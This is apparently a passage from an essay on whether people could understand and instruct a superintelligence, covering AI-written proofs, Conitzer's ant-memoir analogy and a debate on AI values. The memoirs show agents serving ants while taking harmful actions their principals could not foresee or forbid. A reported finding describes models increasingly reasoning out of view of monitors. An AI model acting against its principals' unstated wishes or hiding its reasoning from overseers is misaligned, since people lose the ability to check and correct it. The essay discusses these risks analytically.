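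Other AI proofs of 2026 have been easier to read. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros, with a 199-page explanation that an AI system wrote. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says that it combines many ideas people had toyed with but not managed to put together. At first glance he thought the later proof used "completely different ingredients". Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also published a proof that, under the standard equations, a fluid can start out calm and reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Their paper is 79 pages long, which is ordinary for a difficult result.

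How readable these proofs are depends a lot on whether anyone tried to explain them, not only on how hard the ideas are. But researchers have complained that AI systems explain their arguments badly. A system can apparently become very good at finding proofs before it becomes equally good at teaching them, so a superintelligence that was an excellent mathematician might not be an excellent teacher.

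The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Hidden reasoning isn't necessarily hard to understand. When someone adds 17 and 25 in her head, nobody else in the room can see her reasoning, but any of them could follow it if she spoke aloud. By contrast, every line of the Lean proof is public, and people still can't follow much of it. Hidden reasoning makes it harder to find out whether we could understand it, because we can study only the answer.

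### Instructions from ants

Understanding a superintelligence becomes more urgent if we want to tell it what to do. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that this would be difficult even if the AI were willing to obey, because it would have options that we could never have thought of and that fit our concepts badly. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and writes short memoirs for these humans.

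In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to ant colonies, and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants before the humans spear it. The ants would be horrified if they understood, but they could not have forbidden anteater farms, because they have no concept of a farm.

The ants might try to prevent this by allowing the humans to take only actions that ants can recognise. The humans can then steer an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop a treatment for the fungus, and the colonies collapse. If the humans are allowed only to give information, they can point out food and predators but can't explain what an infection is.

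Giving the humans more freedom causes different problems. In another memoir, they may do anything except alter the ants' hills and surroundings. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect one species on one planet, but never take ants into space, because that would mean changing the hills. In the last memoir, humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. After much controversy, a council decides to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about whether ants would want this.

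The memoirs are persuasive about ants, but they have the same weakness as the comparison with chimpanzees. We can explain an anteater farm to any adult in a sentence. Conitzer recognises that many people working on how to instruct future AI may be imagining a smaller gap between it and us than between us and ants.

A weaker version of the problem arises even if we can understand every option once someone explains it, because we have to give our instructions beforehand. Suppose a landowner in 1750 left money to keep a village supplied with candles forever. She could easily have understood electric light, but she didn't know to mention it, and her trustees can no longer ask her. A superintelligence could ask us. But if it considered millions of options a day, it could ask about only a few, and it would need to know what we care about to choose which ones.

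We might also fail to understand what a superintelligence wanted for itself. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson reports that Faggella, the podcast's host, thinks a future AI's moral values would probably be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to a sea snail. Aaronson replied that something like the Golden Rule might be universal, and that all thriving civilisations might agree on it just as they would agree that 5 is prime. Faggella answered that the rule is mostly mammalian. Aaronson later said that he only wanted to keep open the possibility that it is universal.

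We might still be able to understand the AI's values even if Faggella is right about the Golden Rule. We often understand aims that we don't share, as we would with Wittgenstein's lion. Aims can also be much simpler than the reasoning used to pursue them. AlphaZero's plans puzzled grandmasters, but its aim was to win at chess.

An aim would be harder to understand if it involved a concept we lack. A superintelligence might value some pattern in its own computations that no human language has a word for. We could name the pattern, much as Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma a new word, and learn from examples to predict which of two new cases the superintelligence would prefer. People who learned to predict this well might know enough to bargain with the superintelligence, even if they never understood why anyone would want the pattern.
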